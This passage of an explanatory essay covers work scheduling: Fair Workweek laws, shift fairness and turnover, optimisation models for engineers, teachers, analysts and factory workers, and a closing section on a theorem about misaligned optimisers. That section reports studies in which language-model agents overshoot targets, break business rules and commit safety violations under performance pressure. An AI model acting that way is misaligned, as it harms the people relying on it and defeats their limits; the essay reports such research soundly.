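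The comparison group was small, with only nine stores, and all the managers had volunteered. The measures were introduced together, so nobody can tell which of them worked, and the extra staff alone may have raised sales. Overall turnover did not change, but experienced staff became less likely to leave, which the researchers think explains part of the gain.

If the gain in sales is real, Gap had pushed labour costs below the level its owners would have chosen. This is open-ended maximisation, as in the repair team's plan E, except that here both Gap and its workers lost money. The accounts show payroll every week but never show a sale lost because nobody was free to find the right size. Even so, Gap shortened the notice period from two weeks to ten days when the study ended.

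### Sleep and household budgets

Hourly workers' pay varies with their hours. In a representative American survey from 2016 that Williams and colleagues cite, 80% of hourly workers said their weekly hours fluctuated, by an average of 38% of their usual hours. For someone who usually works 30 hours a week at $15 an hour, that is 11.4 hours, or $171 a week.

Much of the evidence on health comes from the Shift Project, which surveys hourly workers at large American chains. In *Losing sleep over work scheduling?*, Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe (2020) used its 2018 and 2019 data on more than 16,000 workers and found that those with unstable schedules were more likely to have trouble falling asleep, wake during the night and feel tired in the morning. This is a correlation, and people with few other options may end up with both bad schedules and other causes of poor sleep. Equitable Growth's *New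 research shows links between the quality of U.S. retail workers' schedules* argues that bad schedules are still a plausible cause of poor health and wellbeing, partly because the associations in the project's data grow stronger with more exposure to such schedules.

A scheduling law allows a better test, because it changes the schedules of many workers at once, whatever their circumstances. Seattle's took effect in July 2017. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin surveyed workers at large chains before and after, and compared the change in Seattle with the change in similar cities (*difference-in-differences*). Schneider and Harknett's summary of the results reports that the share of workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 11 percentage points. The share whose employer had cancelled a shift in the past month fell by 7 points, the share whose shift times had changed fell by 9, and the share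 who had worked a clopening fell by 6.

Seattle's workers also reported better sleep, greater wellbeing and less material hardship, but no reduction in psychological distress. The survey began only a year before the law took effect, so the researchers could not thoroughly check whether outcomes in Seattle and the other cities had followed the same trend before then.

### Fair Workweek laws

Seattle's law is one of ten American *Fair Workweek* laws. San Francisco's came first, in 2015, and eight other cities and Oregon followed. They mostly cover large chains in retail and food service. Nearly all require 14 days' notice of schedules, and employers must pay extra for later changes. In Seattle, a worker gets one hour's pay when an employer changes the time of a shift, and half pay for the hours lost when an employer cancels one. Workers there may also refuse a shift that starts less than 10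 hours after their last one ended, and get one and a half times their normal pay if they accept it.

These payments work like a soft constraint, since the employer may still change a shift at the last minute but now has to pay for it. Whether that changes the decision depends on the price. If the fictitious café had to pay half the wage whenever it didn't call the worker in, the average cost of an on-call shift would rise from $18 to

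$$0.3 \times 60 + 0.7 \times 30 = \$39,$$

which is still less than the $60 for a firm shift. At half pay, keeping someone on call stays cheaper unless the café is certain to need them.

The broadest evaluation, *Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026), compares workers covered by the laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York, Philadelphia and Chicago with workers elsewhere. It uses survey data from 87,123 workers at 217 large firms, collected between 2017 and 2023.

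| Outcome | Before the laws | Estimated effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | +13 points | Yes |
| Clopening in the past month | 45% | −8 points | Yes |
| Change of timing in the past month | 65% | −7 points | Yes |
| Cancelled shift in the past month | 15% | −3 points | No |
| On-call shift in the past month | 24% | −1 point | No |
| Usual weekly hours | 33.6 | −0.4 hours | No |

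Cancellations and on-call shifts did not change. The researchers suggest this was because managers were unsure when they owed extra pay, or took advantage of unclear rules. Another reason may be that an on-call shift costs employers little.

Results also varied between places with similar laws. The share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 25 percentage points in New York but by only about 5 in Philadelphia. New York has imposed the largest penalties for violations, so enforcement probably matters, though the researchers lack direct evidence for this. In Chicago, where the law took effect early in the pandemic, cancelled shifts and changes to shift times rose slightly. The survey also has weaknesses, since it recruits workers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and only about 1.1% of the people who see one provide data.

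Employers' own records also show the effect on notice. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, by Kwon and Raman, uses data from seven retail chains in Los Angeles, where the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%. However, start times and weekly hours became no more consistent, so a worker can get two weeks' notice of a schedule completely different from the last. Kwon disclosed consulting income from some of the retailers' suppliers, but none from the retailers.

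### Fewer hours or fewer jobs?

Business groups have strongly opposed these laws. *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (2024) notes that employers worry that losing flexibility will make them less efficient. Critics also predict that managers who must pay for late changes will initially schedule fewer hours, or recover the cost through lower wages and benefits.

Schneider and colleagues found no sign of lower wages or benefits. They estimated a loss of 0.37 hours of work a week, which was not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.72, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.8 hours to a gain of 1.0. A loss of 1.8 hours would be about 5% of a typical worker's weekly hours.

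The strongest evidence for the critics comes from Yelowitz, whose 2022 study of four laws found a 9-point increase in part-time work compared with full-time work. His data come from a general government survey that identifies poorly which workers the laws cover. Gruber found no overall effect on employment or hours in Oregon, but a gain for men and a loss for women. An earlier version of Kwon and Raman's paper reported 12% less hiring in Philadelphia, but the final version covers only Los Angeles and finds no reduction there. Less hiring is also partly an intended effect of the laws, since many require employers to offer extra hours to existing staff before hiring anyone new.

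In New York, Pickens and Sojourner found that the law had no effect on the number of fast-food jobs. The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* offers a reason. A penalty for cutting shifts encourages employers to schedule fewer people, a penalty for adding shifts encourages them to schedule more, and the two effects can cancel out.

A law that employers ignore would also have no effect on jobs. That may have happened in Oregon, where researchers who interviewed 98 workers concluded that the law was broadly ineffective. It is less likely in New York, where schedules improved more than anywhere else in the five-law study.

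In one of the smallest studies, 78 working parents in Emeryville, California, answered daily text messages about their work. Some had jobs covered by the law, and others had similar jobs that were not covered. After the law took effect, covered parents worked about the same total hours, but on fewer days and for longer each day. A parent with a 90-minute round trip would save that much travel time for each day cut, for the same pay.

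Schneider and Harknett reviewed nine studies and found no conclusive evidence of harm to hours or employment. They co-wrote three of the studies, but their conclusion agrees with most of the other six.

### Worse shifts than a colleague's

A team's schedule may be good on average but bad for some of its workers. In a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper, Tsai, Buell and Farronato studied about 167,000 shifts worked by 1,189 employees at nine restaurants between late 2021 and November 2023. *Workers with worse shifts than their colleagues were more likely to leave* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the results. The researchers first asked workers to rate schedules. Workers tended to give higher ratings to schedules with consistent days and more days of work, and lower ratings to those with very long shifts, variable weekly hours or clopenings (closing one night and opening the next morning).

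They then estimated how likely a worker was to leave in any two-week period. For a worker with a poor schedule, the probability was 5.10% if colleagues had better schedules and 2.61% if colleagues' schedules were poor too. Over a year of 26 such periods, if nothing else changed, the probability of leaving would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0510)^{26} \approx 74\%$$

in the first case and about 50% in the second.

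These associations come from one restaurant group and don't prove that the comparison with colleagues made anyone resign. Better schedules tended to go to employees who sold more per guest and were less likely to leave anyway. Managers may have been rewarding their best sellers, in which case people with poor schedules may have had other reasons to leave. In a separate controlled experiment, being worse off than others lowered people's sense of fairness and their intention to stay. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, but it measured only what people said they would do.

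In *Workplace Stratification of Scheduling Practices as a Source of Social Comparison*, Storer found a similar pattern in workers' reports. Workers who felt their schedules were worse than their coworkers' were much less satisfied and more inclined to leave, while those who felt theirs were better were only slightly more satisfied, if at all. In *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) analysed 280 million shifts at 20 retail chains and found that the best predictor of departures also differed between workplaces. It might be short rest at one site and refused requests for time off at another.

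An employer that wanted only to reduce turnover could misuse the restaurant result by giving everyone equally bad shifts, because the lower figure, 2.61%, is for workers whose colleagues also had poor schedules. In the restaurants' data, a more even distribution of good shifts was associated with lower turnover but had no detectable link to sales or tips, whereas better average schedules were associated with higher sales and tips.

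## Four research models that count workers' costs

Most of the scheduling systems described so far did not account for workers' journeys, training and fatigue, so any correction had to come from managers, staff or the law. Four recent research models instead include such costs from the start, for repair engineers, teachers, financial analysts and factory workers. Each research team worked with a real employer's data or experts, but none of the papers reports how the schedules affected workers.

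### Training an engineer or flying one in

Senthooran, Le Bodic and Stuckey (2021), in *Optimising Training for Service Delivery*, planned training for a multinational company that services complex equipment in Australia. Their data covered about 8,800 jobs over two years, 113 skills and 53 engineers. An engineer can take a job only if they have every skill it requires. If no engineer in the customer's state qualifies, the company can fly one in, hire a local contractor or train one of its own engineers in that state.

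For a job lasting $d$ days, an engineer from another state costs an extra

$$F + A\,d,$$

where $F$ is the return flight and $A$ is a day's accommodation. A course that costs $T$ pays for itself once it replaces more than $T/(F + Ad)$ of these trips. With made-up prices of 500 for the flight and 200 a day, a three-day job costs an extra 1,100, so a course costing 2,800 pays off on the third trip it prevents.

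The value of a course also depends on who else has the skill. Suppose one engineer in a state has skills A and B, and a colleague has only C. Two five-day jobs come in together, one needing A and the other B. The first engineer could do both, but one customer would have to wait five days. If the colleague takes a course in A or B, whichever is cheaper, both jobs can start at once. A course in the other skill would then be worth much less.

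Because the decisions affect each other, the researchers split the problem into three steps. The first uses a year of past jobs to find the skills each state lacks. The second decides which engineers learn which skills, at the lowest combined cost of training and travel. The third assigns and schedules the jobs at the lowest travel cost, with every job starting within a maximum waiting time. Because the waiting time is a limit and not an objective, sending engineers on extra trips to beat it does not count as an improvement.

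A single model that made all these decisions together ran for much longer and often did worse. In one month it trained nobody and sent engineers to other states 64 times, while the three-step method taught five skills, sent engineers to other states 31 times and cost 9% less in total. A weaker solver led to more travel here because travel is in the objective, whereas it led to less for the fictitious repair team.

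The main test covered a year, with a maximum wait of 30 days. The paper doesn't name the currency.

| | No training | Up to one new skill per engineer | Up to two new skills per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New skills taught | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| Jobs done by an engineer from another state | 517 | 189 | 184 |
| Customers' total wait (days) | 10,069 | 8,591 | 8,256 |
| Training cost | 0 | 54,000 | 56,500 |
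| Travel cost | 2,492,300 | 1,692,800 | 1,681,100 |
| Total cost | 2,492,300 | 1,746,800 | 1,737,600 |

Nineteen courses cut interstate jobs by 63% and the total cost by 30%. On average, a course cost about 2,800 and prevented 17 interstate jobs that would each have cost about 2,400 in travel. Allowing a second course per engineer saved only another 0.5% and concentrated the training on fewer people, with four engineers learning two skills and twelve learning one.

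Training also made faster service possible. When the researchers halved the maximum wait to 15 days, the untrained workforce had no workable schedule in two of the twelve months. With one new skill per engineer, all twelve months had a workable schedule, with costs about 3% higher and six more interstate jobs.

The saving was similar, at 29%, when the company could also hire contractors. In one set of those results, costs rose sharply when engineers could learn two skills. But the solver ran out of time in half of the months, and two months have identical figures, so training probably didn't cause the rise.

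Senthooran and colleagues measured the benefit of training against their own model's schedule without training, because the company's real method of assigning jobs was too complex to simulate. The 30% saving is therefore relative to that schedule, not to what the company was spending. They also gave the model every job in advance, whereas real calls arrive without warning, and had it plan one month at a time because a whole year was too hard to solve.

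Training has a price in this model but takes no time. The researchers justify this by saying that a course lasts only a few days. That may be reasonable for one course, but it leaves out the work of keeping a skill. *A Mixed-Integer Model for Skill Development in a Multi-Skilled Workforce* (Robins, 2019) describes a model, developed with Boeing, in which aircraft technicians' authorisations expire unless the technicians gain enough experience to renew them. Dutch train drivers likewise had to extend their route knowledge before they could have more varied work.

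The company received the finished tool. The researchers write that less travel improves staff wellbeing, but they report nothing from the engineers. They also give only the total number of trips, so a few people with rare skills could still be making most of them.

### Teachers who work at several schools

In the Greek prefecture of Ilia, secondary teachers who don't have enough lessons at their main school fill the rest of their week at others. Its 57 secondary schools are 41.5 km apart on average and 116 km at most. In *Multi-Criteria Analysis of Optimal Educational Teacher Allocation System*, Gavriil and Giannikos (2025) built a model to decide who teaches which lesson at which school, how many days they spend there, how much overtime they work and which extra teachers to hire. Their case study had 100 available teachers and 79 lessons to cover.

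The model seeks to minimise six quantities. One is financial cost, and the other five represent conditions that the researchers expect to harm teaching: travel between schools, the number of schools each teacher serves, overtime, lessons outside a teacher's main subject, and insecure contracts. A lesson scores 1 if it is in the teacher's main subject, and 2 or 3 if it is further from it. A permanent teacher scores 1 for insecurity, a substitute 2 and an hourly teacher 3.

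They first solved the model six times, minimising a different cost each time, and took the average result for each cost as its target. Then they used goal programming to find a plan that met all six targets. A second run reduced the costs as far as possible without letting any rise above that plan's levels. In their notation, "overachievement" means exceeding a cost target, which is bad.

The final plan cost 77% less than the average of the six single-goal plans, with 60% less travel and 95% less overtime. These percentages exaggerate the improvement because the average includes plans nobody would choose, such as the €867,316 plan that minimised only the number of schools. It is better to compare the final plan with the cheapest single-goal plan.

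| | Cheapest plan | Plan with least travel | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | €65,289 | €512,131 | €102,979 |
| Travel payments | €19,689 | €10,291 | €21,379 |
| Extra schools served | 76 | 59 | 46 |
| Weekly overtime, all teachers | 59 hours | 290 hours | 12 hours |
| Score for lessons outside main subject | 195 | 182 | 162 |
| Score for insecure contracts | 5 | 60 | 6 |

The final plan costs €37,690 more than the cheapest plan, but it cuts overtime by 80% and the number of extra schools by 39%. Its teachers travel 9% further, even though the model counts travel as a burden in its own right. This is partly because minimising cost alone already keeps journeys fairly short, since the total includes mileage payments. The model also balances travel against four other burdens.

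Gavriil and Giannikos then doubled the current mileage rate of €0.15 per kilometre. At the current rate, the final plan's payments correspond to about 142,500 km. At the doubled rate, the distance fell by 11% to about 127,000 km, because the new plan used an hourly teacher for 15 hours a week instead of sending permanent staff so far. As in home care, paying for travel was a reason to shorten it. But while permanent teachers travelled less, somebody else got an insecure part-time job, and the score for insecure contracts rose from 6 to 9.

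The model measures travel from a teacher's main school, so it leaves out the trip from home, even though the researchers cite work on anxiety and depression among teachers who travel far from home. It also adds up all the teachers' journeys, so one teacher driving 400 km a week counts the same as four driving 100 km each.

The researchers used real data from the prefecture but did not compare their plan with the assignments the local council made. They suggest the plan as a starting point for the officials, whose own process can take more than a month. They do not report any use of it with real staff.

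### Interesting tasks on an overfull day

Fund managers must publish the value of a share in each fund at the end of the trading day. Analysts first check possible errors in the trading data, many of which turn out to be false alarms. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that assigns these checks to analysts. Two of the paper's five authors work at OnCorps, a company in Bristol, and the model is intended for one of the world's ten largest asset managers.

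Each analyst's list of tasks gets a score of

$$U_a = C_a \times \bar{\gamma}_a \times \bar{\zeta}_a.$$

Here $C_a$ is the probability that analyst $a$ finishes the list in the time available, with more weight on urgent tasks. The term $\bar{\gamma}_a$ is the average chance that a task is a real error, and $\bar{\zeta}_a$ is how much the analyst likes that kind of work. Wellbeing is the product of $\bar{\gamma}_a$ and $\bar{\zeta}_a$. The researchers assume that finding a real error is rewarding and that a false alarm is tedious. They intend to measure preferences with a questionnaire in which analysts rate each type of task.

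The first factor also protects fast workers, because their chance of finishing falls with each added task. A system that minimised total working time would keep giving tasks to the quickest person. For example, with the uncertainty in the paper's test data, an analyst who has eight hours for two 2-hour tasks and one 4-hour task, all equally urgent, has a 50% chance of finishing. Adding a half-hour task reduces that chance to about 29%.

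The system then multiplies all the analysts' scores, which favours an even division. Two scores of 0.5 give a product of 0.25, while 0.8 and 0.2, which have the same average, give only 0.16.

Multiplying the three numbers also lets a gain in one make up for a loss in another. A list with a 90% chance of completion, half real errors and a preference score of 0.6 gets 0.27. A list with a 60% chance of completion, three quarters real errors and the same preference score also gets 0.27. The second analyst has more interesting work but is four times as likely to run out of time, in which case the business could miss a deadline or the analyst could have to stay late. The model rates the two lists as equally good, but the researchers did not test whether analysts would agree.

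They searched for good allocations with a *genetic algorithm*, which starts with many random solutions, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats this over several generations. Theirs used 500 solutions and 50 generations. It beat both a *greedy* method, which gives each task in turn to whoever improves the total score most, and *hill climbing*, which starts from the greedy result and keeps any swap of two tasks that improves the score.

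They also simulated two managers. One gave each task to the analyst who had historically been fastest at it until that person was overloaded, and the other gave everybody about the same number of tasks. With 65 tasks and 10 analysts, every version of the genetic algorithm raised the probability of finishing everything by a factor of at least ten million. The increase is so large because this probability is calculated by multiplying the ten analysts' individual chances together. If each analyst's chance rose from 10% to 50%, the product would rise by a factor of $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million.

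The allocations were also fairer than the simulated managers', with a smaller gap between the best and worst lists. With the wellbeing goals added, the chance of completion was still far higher than the managers achieved. Duckworth and colleagues plot these results but don't state how much the wellbeing goals lowered the chance of completion compared with the version that ignored them.

For privacy reasons, the published tests used simulated tasks and analysts, including invented preferences. The managers were also simulated, so outperforming them doesn't show that the model would outperform an experienced manager who knows the team. In practice, a manager would review each plan before using it.

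In the tests, the team also had between 1% and 10% more work than it had time for, to reflect the heavy workload in asset management. For an eight-hour day, that is 5 to 48 extra minutes of work. The software can warn a manager about a large overload, but the amount of work and the number of real errors are fixed within the model. It can share the interesting tasks more evenly, but it can't give the team as a whole more of them or shorten its day.

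### Car parts that were ready too early

*Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler for a factory that makes car parts such as doors and hoods. The scheduler first decides when to make each batch and on which production line, then decides who works on each line. The researchers had tried to make both decisions together, but the solver often found no workable plan in a reasonable time.

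The first stage minimises

$$Z = w_c\, C_{\max} + w_\tau \sum_g \max(0,\; e_g - d_g),$$

where $e_g$ is the time batch $g$ is finished, $d_g$ is its due date and $C_{\max}$ is the time the last batch is finished. The weights $w_c$ and $w_\tau$ set how much the total length of the schedule matters compared with lateness.

Suppose a batch is due on Friday at 14:00. Its lateness is 0 whether it is ready on Tuesday at noon or Friday at noon, but if it is ready on Tuesday, the factory has to store it for three more days. If it is also the last batch in the plan, the earlier finish improves the first term by 4,320 minutes. The resulting schedule has very little idle time.

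Car industry experts who tested the system noticed that finishing parts early can add storage costs before shipping, and the researchers agree that this follows directly from their objective. This is a small but unusually clear case of overachievement, because the target is a date and the schedule finishes parts before it. The solver worked correctly, but the objective omits the cost of finishing early. The factory itself pays for the storage, so there is no dispute about whose interests should count, unlike in the cases of delivery riders and train crews. The paper doesn't say how early the parts were or what storing them cost.

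The same objective also led to the opposite complaint, that some batches had arbitrary-looking idle gaps before them. In one example, the solver could delay a batch by up to a full day without changing $Z$, so nothing in the objective favored one time over another.

Nasuta and colleagues suggest a measure that penalises both lateness and excessive earliness. The simplest version would replace each batch's lateness with $|e_g - d_g|$, its distance from the due date in either direction. The weight on the schedule's length would also have to come down, because with equal weights, finishing the last batch a minute sooner would shorten the schedule by a minute but add a minute of earliness, leaving the total score unchanged.

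This correction would protect the factory from storage costs, but it wouldn't necessarily help the workers. The model fixes production times in the first stage and accounts for workers' fatigue and preferences only in the second. The work is physically demanding, and the researchers did not test whether the dense schedule made it more so.

In the second stage, the model assigns workers only to jobs they are medically cleared to do. It scores each possible assignment from 0 to 1 on the worker's experience, preference and *resilience*. A higher resilience score means the job strains that person less. Resilience scores come from wearable sensors that record signals such as heart rate. According to Paletta (2024), they were meant to support wellbeing and avoid illness and absence.

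The planner chooses which of these scores to favour. The table shows the average scores when a greedy method assigned the workers.

| What the planner favours | Experience | Preference | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Experience | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Preference | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Resilience | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Workers' interests can conflict with each other. Favouring resilience instead of preference raises the resilience score by 0.11 but lowers the preference score by 0.18, so workers get work that strains them less but that they also like less. Favouring all three keeps most of the preference score.

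Two more elaborate methods gave similar results, except when one of them, based on reinforcement learning (which learns by trial and error on practice problems), was set to favour resilience. It also reached 0.47 for resilience, but with 0.48 for preference and 0.43 for experience. On these averages, the greedy plan was not Pareto-efficient, because workers could have had more of the jobs they liked without extra strain.

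Averages don't show how the work was divided between individuals. For that, the model has a fairness score,

$$S_{\text{fair}} = 1 - 4\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of workers' average preference scores. Two workers with averages of 0.8 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.04 and a fairness score of 0.84. If both had 0.3, the score would be a perfect 1, although both would be worse off. When the planner favours only experience or resilience, preference has no weight of its own, so nothing in the reward discourages this kind of equality. The researchers say that their method improved fairness over simpler ones, but they report no fairness scores, and on the scores they do report the greedy method did about as well as the others.

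Ten experts rated the plans in 16 sessions, though one passage of the paper describes ten sessions covering 16 different weeks. They gave the production schedules an average of 8.03 out of 10 and the worker assignments 8.47. They objected that some workers had to change lines during a shift without good reason, and that the system assigned machine operators to set-up periods, when specialists do the work.

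The planning scenarios were simulated, and the paper has no ratings from the workers. It leaves the effects on satisfaction and staff turnover to future research. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a final report on the system's "potential" at the site, which suggests a trial rather than routine use.

### What the models measured and what they assumed

| Workers | What the model records about them | What it assumes |
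|---|---|---|
| Repair engineers | Skills, home state, cost of courses and trips | Training takes no working time, and fewer trips improve wellbeing |
| Teachers | Main school, subject, type of contract, available hours | Travel payments represent the burden of travel, and only the total matters |
| Financial analysts | Speed at each type of task, available hours, preferences | Real errors are rewarding, and interesting work can make up for a higher risk of running late |
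| Factory workers | Preferences, experience, medical clearance, sensor readings | Work is fair if everyone's average preference score is equal |

Most of these records describe workers before the schedule starts. The factory's sensors come closest to measuring how the work affects people, but using them means workers must let their employer monitor their bodies. None of the four studies followed workers afterwards to see whether they slept better, were ill less often or stayed in the job longer. The 63% fall in interstate jobs comes from a simulation and the 8.47 is an expert rating of a plan, so neither is evidence that working lives improved.

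The small Danish home care trial came closer, because carers reported their fatigue before and during the new schedules. A similar test with the Australian engineers could compare their trips, sick leave and short survey answers before and after the training.

Such a test would also have to record what managers did with the time saved. Fewer nights in hotels could give workers more evenings at home, or the company could fill the extra days with more calls. The same scheduling model could therefore help workers at one company and add to their workload at another. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, compared two car companies in Belgium and Italy to examine how management's approach shapes the effect of AI-based systems on staff.

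## Why an optimiser overshoots: a theorem and tests on AI agents

The car-parts scheduler finished parts too early because its objective left out the cost of storing them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, an optimiser that pursues only some of the things people care about will eventually leave them worse off than when it started, with no limit to how much worse.

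### The omitted-attributes theorem

The model describes the world by $L$ *attributes*, which are things a person values and wants more of. For a repair service, these might be same-day calls, low costs, and the engineers' rest and free evenings. A state of the world is a list of attribute levels $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_L)$, and $U(s)$ is its total value to the person. The objective covers only $J < L$ attributes, because some are hard to measure and nobody thought of others.

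Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ measures how many resources a state uses. Both $U$ and $C$ rise whenever any attribute rises, so more of any attribute is better but uses more resources. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum, $b_i$.

The first result is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If the engineers had more rest than the minimum, cutting it slightly would free resources for answering more calls. That would raise the objective, so the optimiser could not have settled.

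This need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be comfortable. The second result says when it is one, and it has two conditions:

- For any level of value $u$, the possible states worth at least $u$ form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than $u$.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, meaning that its minimum $b_k$ is low enough.

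The optimiser then ends up in states worth less than $u$. Compactness guarantees a maximum score on the objective among the possible states worth at least $u$. From a state with that score, lowering the omitted attribute a little further frees resources for an attribute that the objective includes, which raises the score. The new state scores above the maximum, so it must be worth less than $u$. An optimiser that keeps raising its score eventually exceeds that maximum too. The argument works for any $u$, however low, as long as the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

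Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

the value gained per unit of resources spent on it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as each attribute grows, the first condition holds (given two technical assumptions about $U$ and $C$). The fictitious repair team had this problem, because its 99th percentage point took far more travel than its 83rd.

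### A worked example

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only A and B in the objective.

The table shows one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below 0, that A and B start at 2 each, and that the members of each pair stay equal.

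| A and B, each | C and D, each | Objective (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.56 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the optimiser raises total value, because A and B were low and C and D were high. Total value peaks at 20 and then falls. The last step adds only 0.14 to the objective and lowers total value by 1.86. The objective rises in every row, so a manager who watches only A and B doesn't see when total value starts to fall.

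### Remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the objective is a gain in total value. In the example, this stops all progress, because the starting state already uses all the resources and A and B can't rise unless C or D falls. This remedy works better when a schedule contains waste, such as a detour that a better route would avoid. An attribute is also hard to hold constant if nobody has thought of it.

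Another remedy is to revise the objective regularly. At each review, the designers look at the current state and put the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the objective. In the example, the sensitivity of each attribute is $1/(2s_i)$, which at the start is 0.25 for A and B and about 0.07 for C and D, so optimising A and B is right at first. When all four reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1, and the designers should stop the optimiser to get the full value of 20.

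This works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources. A wasteful one might destroy a great deal of C for a tiny gain in A, and the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately. Reviews must also come quickly enough to detect the turning point. If people combine the two remedies, letting the optimiser trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one while holding the rest constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

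Netherlands Railways came close to regular revision when analysts ran TURNI hundreds of times and took the results back to the crews. The Chinese delivery platforms also revised their time limits constantly, but they used trip records, which included how long a ride took but not how dangerous it was.

### Where real schedules break the assumptions

Labour law can raise the minimum, but this prevents the loss only if the minimum is high enough. In the example, the break-even point is 2. If a rule kept C and D at 4 or above, the optimiser would finish at 19.66, which is better than the start. With a minimum of 1, it would finish at 16, which is worse.

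In the theorem, cutting an omitted attribute always frees resources. But drivers who lose rest or variety may strike, resign or make mistakes, all of which make the trains less punctual. Past that point, the cut gains nothing even by the employer's own measure. A solver will stop there only if its model includes these reactions, and TURNI's model had no term for a strike.

The theorem also concerns one person who values every attribute. That fits the car parts factory, which paid for its own storage, and Gap, which seems to have lost sales by cutting staff hours. It fits less well when an employer doesn't mind how far its carers drive unpaid. That employer may be satisfied with the result, and the loss appears only if $U$ also includes the carers' interests.

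Finally, some measures have a ceiling. A repair team can't answer more than 100% of its calls on the same day, so once it reaches 100%, the solver can't raise the measure further by taking more of the engineers' time. How much the engineers have lost by then depends on the employer, and the theorem gives no figure.

### Do language models stop at a target?

The optimiser in the theorem overshoots because its designers left something out, but language models may overshoot even when their instructions are complete. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They gave each model four simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps. At every step the model received the rules, the full history and a separate score for each goal, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

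In the simplest task, the model had to keep a level $H_t$ near a target by choosing how much to add:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + a_t + \Delta_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the amount added and $\Delta_t$ is a random whole number from −5 to 3. This random change lowers the level by 1 per step on average, so the model needs to add about 1 per step. It earns a point for each unit it adds, but once the level is more than 10 away from the target, it loses ten points for every unit of distance. A model that started on target and always added 5 would be about 12 units too high after three steps, and would then lose about 120 points in a step while earning 5.

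Both models largely succeeded at this. But when they had two independent levels to control, both systematically drove one far past its target, and one model added larger and larger amounts. Sometimes they stopped correcting the other level.

In another task, each model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals that started at 110 and 120. Each extra unit earned less as a total grew, and there was a penalty for imbalance. Over 100 steps, an even balance would earn about 337 points. Putting everything into the first total would earn about 232 before the penalty, which would reach nearly 500 points per step by the end. Even so, both models often put everything into one total. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that an explicit hint about balance improved the results considerably, but some runs still failed.

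In the last task, models harvested a resource that grows back. Starting from a full stock of 20 units, a model could take 5 per step indefinitely, but taking all 20 at once would leave it with 1 per step afterwards. GPT-4o mini usually took too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much but did not exhaust the stock.

Some runs went well to the end, and many others did so for tens of steps before failing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the patterns partly by reading the logs by hand, and ten runs per model are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

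The cause is uncertain. The models may have copied their own recent answers instead of following the instructions. A model that happened to add 5 several times would then keep adding 5 and look like a maximiser. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours this explanation but leaves open why the failures happen only with several goals. Either way, the problem differs from the one in the theorem. With the same penalties, nothing pushes a conventional solver past the target, so correcting the objective is enough, but it wasn't enough for these language models.

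### Tests of larger and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tasks on 2026 models. A related test suggests that larger models do better. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) had groups of identical agents run a shared fishery for twelve simulated months. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish stock alive for the whole year. GPT-4o mini and all the Llama and Qwen models used it up, usually within two months, after a first catch of more than 70% of the fish. GPT-4o mini failed in both studies, so some of the *BioBlue* failures may be due to the small size of the models more than to a weakness of language models in general.

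Newer models still break rules when they do business tasks. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in real business software. The agents followed every rule in 25.9% of trials and found the best solution in 17.4%. Results varied widely, and open-weight models that had to work by mouse and keyboard scored nothing in more than 500 trials. Each task had a solution that satisfied all the rules, and a conventional solver found it in less than two minutes. If an employer replaced its solver with a language model agent, a rule on rest might stop being a hard constraint in practice, even though it was still in the instructions.

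*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tests AI agents under pressure to misbehave, using 828 cases set in simulated economies. The pressure comes from a user's request, from other participants or from the agent's own pursuit of a performance objective. Eight models committed safety violations in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases. Those rates combine all three kinds of pressure, so they don't show how often a performance objective alone was responsible.

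### Teaching an agent to order onions

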